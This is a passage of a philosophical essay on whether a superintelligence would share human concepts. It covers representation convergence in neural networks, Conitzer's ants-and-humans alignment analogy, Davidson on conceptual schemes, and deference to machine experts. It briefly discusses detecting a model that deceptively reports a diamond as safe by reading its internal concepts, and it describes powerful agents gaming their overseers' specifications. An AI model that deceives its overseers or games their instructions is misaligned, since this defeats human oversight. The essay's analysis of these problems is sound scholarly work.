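In experiments with the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn instead. They trained networks on lists of moves without showing them the board, and the networks made legal moves at least about 90 per cent of the time. When they then trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Further evidence came from tests on five kinds of network, all of which were more likely to treat different boards alike after training on Othello than without training. The networks had apparently sorted positions by which moves were allowed next, since that was all they had needed to predict.

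These results are the clearest evidence that a machine can succeed at a task while lacking concepts we would use for it, but they don't suggest that anything is wrong with the concepts of force or of a board. The networks that kept better track of the board were also better at learning new tasks, such as judging which colour had more pieces. A mind with only one task can manage with odd concepts that suit it, but a superintelligence would have a great many tasks, which favours convergence on our concepts, at least those that are useful for many purposes. Designers can also build some of our concepts into a machine. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues used a network that already contained Newton's laws of motion to recover his law of gravitation from orbital data.

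### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from photographs and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

A model represents each photograph or sentence as a long list of numbers. These numbers don't mean the same thing in different models, so researchers can't compare two models' lists directly. They can instead give both models the same items, for example as photographs to one and as captions to the other, and compare which items each model represents with similar lists. The models agree about a robin if its photograph is closest to a sparrow's photograph in one model and its caption is closest to the sparrow's caption in the other.

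Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network wider or deeper can raise similarity scores between models even if the models have not become more alike. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what scores would arise by chance. After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items showed little sign of convergence. Different models still tended to place the same items near each other, including across photographs and text, but not at the same distances. They therefore proposed a more modest Aristotelian hypothesis, that only the neighbourhoods converge.

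This correction may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it can remove the signs of wider convergence, because it is applied to the best score from many layers. They conclude that the question is still open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a more awkward result for the original hypothesis. On a measure of overall similarity that runs from 0 to 1, trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones scored 0.864. The paper takes this to mean that learning makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from their shared design and shared data. But overall similarity is the kind of measure that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable. Untrained networks have not learned any concepts, so the main lesson may be that two networks can get a high score without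 sharing any. The paper also reports a more troubling finding, that the models' representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Models can therefore represent a problem in similar ways and still fail to solve it.

Even if the models do converge, it isn't clear what they converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on this point. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the models' agreement, since some of that agreement may rest on accidental correlations.

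A simpler explanation is that these models learn from material people produced. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions in words that already sort the world in human ways. If two pupils agree because they read the same textbook, their agreement is little evidence that the textbook is right. Convergence among such models is therefore evidence that they have many of our concepts. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence which learned from its own experiments would keep those concepts, or that they have no defects. AlphaZero is better evidence that such a superintelligence would keep them, because it had no human games to copy, but only for chess concepts.

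Two people can also agree about which things are most alike and still have different concepts. A seventeenth-century sailor and a modern zoologist might both say that the animal most like a whale is a dolphin, but the sailor called them both fish, so the two would disagree about where the boundary between fish and other animals lies.

### Concepts without words

If machines have concepts we lack, we may need names for them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words, some to teach machines exactly what we mean and others to talk about the machines' own concepts. It recommends words that are general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

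Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate the idea with two new words, one that controls how long a language model's answers are and one that makes its answers more varied. Both words are useful, but people already understand length and variety. The examples show that people can give a machine a more exact word for something they want, but not that people can learn a word for something only the machine had noticed. Hewitt and colleagues also assume that humans and machines have different concepts, so their proposal isn't independent evidence for that claim. The grandmasters came closer to learning a machine's concept, and they did it from examples, without new words.

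Researchers at Anthropic have studied which of a language model's internal states it can already put into words (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Their method measures how a pattern of activity affects the words the model later produces, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This picks out concepts the model is ready to mention, whether or not it does. They report that a limited set of such representations is available for the model to describe and reason with, while most of its processing is not. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), place this set in a band of the model's middle layers.

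This could help with the diamond in the vault. If "screen" or "fake" were among the concepts a model was ready to output while answering that the diamond was safe, we would have reason to doubt its answer. But the method finds concepts through the words they lead to, so it is best suited to concepts we already have. It doesn't show how many other concepts the rest of the model contains.

Much of the rest of a network's processing may contain no concepts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the circuits that adjust our posture while we read, and nobody thinks we lack a concept because we can't describe what those circuits do. To test whether a wordless pattern is a concept, researchers could repeat what Schut and colleagues did in chess, collecting examples of the pattern and checking whether another network, or a person, can learn from them to do something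 new. The best candidate for a concept beyond human reach would be a pattern that a network could learn to use but no person could.

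## Concepts beyond human reach

It is hard to give an example of a concept that no human could grasp, because anyone who understood the example would have grasped the concept. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer avoids this problem with an analogy in which humans are to ants as a superintelligence would be to humans. He imagines that ants have somehow put humans to work for them, and tells the story through short memoirs by the humans.

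These humans do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it, rather than what we would think best for them. The analogy is set up this way because people who talk about aligning AI usually hope to tell it what matters to them and not just to trust its judgement. Conitzer, a computer scientist, assumes that each method of control works as designed and asks whether the method would be good for the ants.

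### What the ants could ask for

At first the humans help the ant colonies by building bridges and spearing anteaters. They have no science, so when a disease kills many of the ants, they keep building bridges for the survivors.

In the next memoir the humans may act more freely, and they are driven by the satisfaction of killing an anteater beside a colony. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, drop them next to colonies and spear them, though some anteaters eat a lot of ants first. The ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is, so they could not have forbidden one and would never know what had gone wrong. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, which people could have seen coming.

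Three memoirs are about a fungus that destroys ant colonies. In one, the humans identify the fungus in their spare time, but all they do for the ants is still build bridges and kill predators. In another, they are only allowed to pass on information. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease. In the third, they are allowed to act on their theories, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but the rules forbid an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond anything the ants could understand, and many colonies collapse.

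The ants lack the concepts of a farm and a fungus, but none of this shows that the concepts they do have are defective. They might still be able to judge the results, just as most patients who take penicillin can tell whether they have recovered without being able to explain how it kills bacteria. The ants probably should have asked for fewer dead ants rather than more dead anteaters, though the humans could satisfy even that request by letting fewer ants hatch.

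In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred. The humans have covered Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The ants stay on Earth, in hills built exactly as before, because moving them or changing the hills would violate the concept of the Ant Hill. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills. The ants' concept does not settle that case, but the humans apply it as rigidly as a judge who took the maxim about owning the sky literally.

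The last memoir is by an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that ants would probably want to travel at close to the speed of light if they understood relativity. Time would pass more slowly for the travellers, so they could watch the colonies at home develop at high speed. (At 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, ten years pass at home for every year on the ship.) The Council's members disagreed about this and have now moved on to quantum physics.

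Conitzer doubts that it makes sense to ask what the ants would want here, because an ant that understood relativity would have to be a very different creature. An ant might be turned into such a creature in many ways, and the resulting creatures might disagree about space travel. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for them. Judging by results doesn't help much, since ordinary ants have no opinion on whether a faster view of other colonies is worth the journey.

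He concludes that the ants seem to have no completely satisfactory way to direct their humans, and that many proposals for aligning AI fall short if the AI is as far above us as we are above ants. He also considers milder situations that researchers might reasonably have in mind. AI may surpass us by only a little, so that we could still follow it with effort and help. It may surpass us only in some respects, such as engineering, and be dangerous for that reason alone. It may imitate people well enough to be dangerous while understanding very little. It may be able to build a superintelligence without being one. Or it may surpass us in everything except knowing what it is like to be human, in which case it would still have something to learn from us.

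The most important difference between ants and people may be that people have language. Conitzer accepts that language and culture might let human understanding keep growing, but he sees no reason to be confident that it could reach everything. He notes that, after a century, physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. But they have formed the concepts of quantum theory and use them to predict experiments and design lasers, whereas ants have no comparable concepts of fungus.

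Conitzer also suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete". Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would provide a solution to every other problem in the class. On this view, aligning a superintelligence really well would require solving all of philosophy, including whether there are objective facts about right and wrong. That seems too strong, since nobody needs to decide whether three atoms make seven objects to prevent anteater farms. Conitzer doesn't think the task is hopeless, because computer scientists often find good enough solutions to problems that they can't solve efficiently in general.

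### Could a conceptual scheme be wholly alien?

The ants can't understand anything their humans write. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't make sense of our being in a similar position, faced with a conceptual scheme that has nothing in common with ours. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, and two languages express different schemes only if nobody can translate one into the other.
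2. A wholly alien scheme would therefore need a language with no significant range of sentences that we could translate.
3. To make sense of this, we need some way of recognising a language other than by translating it.
4. The usual suggestion is that a language either organises or fits something, namely the world or our experience of it.
5. We can organise only what has parts. If a language organises the same parts as ours, the two have many things in common to talk about, and we can translate much of it.
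6. If a set of sentences fits all the evidence there could ever be, the sentences are simply true. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
7. We don't understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true independently of translating them.
8. So we can't make sense of a wholly alien scheme.

Davidson illustrates step 5 with a closet. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, so we would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. For step 7, he relies on Tarski's requirement that a theory of truth imply an equivalence for every sentence. For a foreign language, an example is "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

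Davidson also considers an attempt to reach an alien language in stages. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we should wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

Step 7 is the weakest. Tarski requires translation into the language used to state the theory, which need not be ours. A superintelligence could state a theory of truth for one of its languages in another. Davidson could reply that we would have no idea what "truth" meant when we described the machine this way. But we could have some evidence that its signals were true or false. Suppose one machine studies a distant asteroid and sends a long signal to another, which then lands a probe there on its first attempt. We would have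 good reason to think the signal contained accurate information, even if we could not translate any of it.

Davidson treats partial failure of translation separately. Here the problem is to understand a speaker some of whose sentences we can translate:

1. To find out what someone means we must know a good deal about what she believes, and to find out in any detail what she believes we must know what she means.
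2. At the start, all we can observe is which sentences she accepts as true.
3. We can make a start only by assuming that she is right about most things, by our own lights.
4. If she still seems to disagree with us about something, we can attribute this to a different belief or to a different concept, and no evidence forces us to choose.
5. So we could never be in a position to judge that her concepts, or her beliefs, were radically different from ours.

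In Donald Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted boats.) If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from us and has made no mistake about the boat. We can work this out only because we agree with him about so much else.

This argument still allows that a superintelligence could talk to us about brakes and coins and have a million other words that we can't translate. Davidson accepted that one language may have words for things that no word in another language picks out, provided the two share enough for us to notice the difference. His conclusion is also only about what we could judge, and something can exist even if no one can detect it. He thought that if we can't say that schemes differ, we can't say that they are the same either, so he did not infer that all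 minds share one scheme.

### People who stay nine years old

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel took Davidson to believe that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. Nagel replied, as Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability*, that people with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand many truths that other adults understand, including much of mathematics. There could be beings as far above us as we are above them, and those beings might understand truths that we never could. A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books makes a similar comparison with a dog, which can't understand calculus. *Nagel on Mind and Consciousness* gives the name "radical realism" to Nagel's view that people might one day describe the world in ways we could not now understand.

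Suppose a philosopher among the permanent nine-year-olds argued that no truth lies beyond what they can express, because they can't make sense of one that does. He would be wrong, and we could list the truths he had missed. If the argument Nagel attributes to Davidson is no better than his, it doesn't show that nothing lies beyond us. But the example gives little support to the idea of a wholly alien conceptual scheme, because the nine-year-olds can talk to other adults about dogs, breakfast and the weather. Translation fails only in part, and Davidson's argument about partial failure allows for that.

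Edward is less impressed. He says Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our understanding, but never addresses Davidson's reasons, such as the appeal to Tarski. He compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. His criticism seems too harsh, since a convincing counterexample can show that an argument fails before anyone has found the faulty step. But the complaint that Nagel may have the wrong target is fair.

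Edward supports this with a story about a child watching a game of chess. One player resigns, and the other explains that she could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows the rules and every word in the explanation but can't follow it and never will, even after the players demonstrate the moves. So a truth can be expressible in someone's language and still be beyond their understanding. Davidson can therefore accept that a superintelligence knows things we could never understand, as long as its sentences can be translated into our language.

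A sentence may also be beyond us because it is too long. Hofweber (2016), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the example of a list of the distances between every two grains of sand on Earth. There are about 10²⁴ grains, so the list would contain roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances. Nobody could state the whole list, but we could state any one distance, and with unlimited time and memory we could state them all. Hofweber is more interested in whether there are facts that we couldn't represent even then. A superintelligence will know facts that are too long for us to state, but it is harder to say whether it could have concepts that we couldn't acquire in any amount of time.

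### Are there limits at all?

In 1989 the British philosopher Colin McGinn argued that we have already met such a limit. He calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can't reach it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and we can grasp things that monkeys can't, so he sees no reason to think we can grasp everything. His main example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection and about neurons by observing the brain, but neither method shows us how the two are connected. If we invent theoretical concepts to explain what we observe in the brain, we only get more physical concepts. McGinn thinks the connection is natural and that another kind of mind might find it obvious.

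Hofweber notes that it is unclear whether McGinn's limit concerns what we can represent or only what we can understand. We can at least refer to the property, as McGinn does when he argues that we can't grasp it. His argument is also hard to assess because physicists have formed concepts, such as the curvature of spacetime, that are far from anything they can perceive. Even if he is right, our concept of consciousness isn't undermined, because we would still know that consciousness exists and would lack only an explanation of it.

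The physicist David Deutsch rejects such limits. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He draws on a result from the theory of computation, that one general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. If thinking is computation, and people can carry out any program, then a superintelligence could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can use machines to increase ours. Deutsch thinks that the ability to carry out any program is a threshold that we have passed and ants have not, and that there is no higher one, in which case Conitzer's analogy fails.

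Being able to carry out a computation doesn't mean we could understand it. A clerk with pencil, paper and enough time could work through all AlphaZero's calculations for one move and get the right answer without learning why the move was good. Deutsch could reply that the clerk can then look for an explanation, as people have done with planets and diseases. This is reasonable if a fairly short explanation exists. But someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 2.6 billion words in sixty years, so she could never finish an explanation of three billion words, let alone think it over. Storing it on a computer would not help her understand it.

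Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, is much less hopeful. He regards language as perhaps the most important tool people have developed for extending their intelligence, but calls it "horribly limited". Deutsch and Wolpert could both cite the history of science, because it shows people acquiring concepts their ancestors lacked but can't show any concepts that people are unable to acquire.

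Hofweber (2017), in *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2*, suggests why we might not notice a limit on what we can represent. If someone knew only the integers, she could add, subtract and multiply them for ever without reaching a half, so she might conclude that there are no other numbers. We might likewise mistake the part of reality that we can represent for the whole. Hofweber thinks the rest would be irrelevant to everyday life and even to most science.

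But she would notice the gap as soon as she tried to share three loaves equally between two people. We might similarly notice a gap in our own concepts if it affected something we needed to do. Learning about fractions would not show her that she had been wrong about 2 + 2. Likewise, a superintelligence could introduce us to a hidden part of reality without changing our existing concepts.

### Languages built differently

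The missing concepts might not even be of a familiar type. Matti Eklund, who raised the possibility of untranslatable languages in the debate about existence, develops it in his book *Alien Structure* (2024). His *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* starts with a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a language without nouns. Instead of a word for the moon, its speakers have a verb, "to moon", and to report that the moon rose above the river they say something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Some philosophers, including Wilfrid Sellars, have thought that such a language describes the world more faithfully, because the world consists of processes and not things. But verbs are familiar too, and Eklund asks whether a language could have expressions of a kind that has no equivalent in any human language.

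*How to Speak an Alien Language* (Richardson 2026) explains that the sentence "Socrates is wise" presents the world as containing an object that has a property. An alien language would present the world as having some other structure, without objects or properties. If Sider is right that one language fits the structure of the world best, that language might be alien, in which case nouns and verbs would be a poor guide to what the world is fundamentally like.

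An obvious objection is that Eklund has just described these languages in English. He replies that we can describe alien structure without presenting it. "The number of dinosaurs is zero" seems to be true for the same reason as "There are no dinosaurs", but it misleadingly implies that the fact involves a number. Our best descriptions of alien structure might all be misleading in this way.

Suppose we overhear some angels using the word "flurg". We could introduce a word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever the angels mean by "flurg", if they mean anything. Richardson calls this piggybacking. Eklund says that even if F refers to the right thing, we don't represent it in the way the angels do. Richardson answers that nothing in the form of our words prevents us from doing so. If the crossbar of the letter A stands for Socrates and the rest of the letter stands for wisdom, the whole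 letter displays the fact that Socrates is wise as clearly as the sentence "Socrates is wise" does. Similarly, we could construct sentences with a part for each part of the angels' sentences, joined in corresponding ways.

Richardson concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can, but that we may lack direct understanding. When a friend says that it is raining, we immediately think of rain. With the angels' language, we might know only that one sentence means that flurg is present and another that it is absent, without being able to think what the angels think when they hear them. This is a more convincing account of what would make a language alien, but it also shows how little we gain by having a word for something. If a superintelligence told us that flurg was increasing, we could repeat this to other people without knowing whether it was good or bad.

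### Ontological cluelessness

We might lack some concepts, and the ones we have might also be inadequate. In *Ontological Cluelessness*, niplav (2025) gives that name to a state in which people have not yet found the right basic categories for making sense of the universe. In the strongest version of the idea, every category is in doubt, while weaker versions exempt some, such as knowledge or the concept of a concept. niplav thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that humanity is in this state, because evolution did not select our ancestors very strongly for understanding the cosmos or for philosophical ability.

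People could escape from it by adding new categories or dropping old ones, though niplav also allows for a third way that we can't yet describe. Most of niplav's possible past examples look like additions, such as the invention of mathematics and the concept of causality. People knew that fire boils water before they had a general concept of causality, and they did not have to give this up afterwards. The move from animism to belief in many gods and then in one is closer to a replacement. The past therefore gives more support to the idea that we lack some important concepts than to the idea that all our present ones are useless.

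niplav admits that the estimate is "fraught", because a better understanding of the world might overturn the notion of probability. This is a serious difficulty for the strongest version. To give a claim a probability of 30 per cent, we have to give its denial 70 per cent, which assumes that exactly one of the two is true. If truth and denial are among the categories that might be useless, it is unclear what the number measures. Nobody could bet on the claim either, because there is no result that both sides would have to recognise as settling the bet. We could reinterpret the estimate as a 30 per cent chance that people will one day stop using the concept of probability. That is at least a clear prediction, but people might stop for bad reasons.

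The weaker versions don't have this problem, because we can doubt concepts such as matter or consciousness while keeping probability and truth. They are also at least as likely as the strongest version, since anyone who has every category wrong has matter and consciousness wrong too. Giving each weaker version its own probability estimate, and the strongest none, would be more informative. The strongest version may still be true, but we can't use evidence to support it if evidence is one of the concepts in doubt.

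### Deferring to experts we cannot follow

When we let F refer to whatever the angels call flurg, we rely on the angels as Putnam relied on people who could recognise an elm. Putnam could refer to elms without understanding botany, so presumably the experts could be machines whose reasoning nobody understands. Our word "elm" would keep its reference as long as it remained tied to the original trees and the machines' judgements depended on what those trees were like.

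It is harder to know whether the experts are still talking about what we meant. In 1979 the American philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, the man accepts that he was wrong and doesn't insist that he meant something else by the word. He can understand the correction, look it up and ask another doctor. Suppose instead that a machine, for reasons no human could follow, tells a woman with inflamed joints that she doesn't have arthritis. The machine may have discovered something about the disease, or it may have started using the word for a different condition that it finds more useful to distinguish.

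She could still compare results. If a drug cures nearly everyone the machine diagnoses with arthritis and hardly anyone else with swollen joints, the machine has probably found a real difference between the two groups. She would be in Archimedes' position with the false gold. We can therefore sensibly defer to experts we don't understand if we can observe differences between the groups they distinguish.

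This safeguard disappears if the machine defers to us in turn. Suppose the last botanists retire and everyone asks a language model which trees are elms. If the model answers by predicting what people would say, and people repeat its answers, nobody's judgement depends on the trees. The word "elm" might still refer to elms for a while because of the original samples, but nobody could use it to find one. Eventually it might refer to some other tree. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and came to name the island after Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard.

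Nobody could defer in this way about truth as a whole. Accepting an expert's answer means taking it to be true, so we need the concept of truth before we can defer to anyone. We could tell a machine that "happiness" means whatever it discovers happiness to be, but the candidates are already known, and there is no hidden structure, like that of gold, to determine which is right. The machine would have to choose one itself, and its choice would settle what we meant, so we would in effect have appointed Conitzer's Council to decide what we want.
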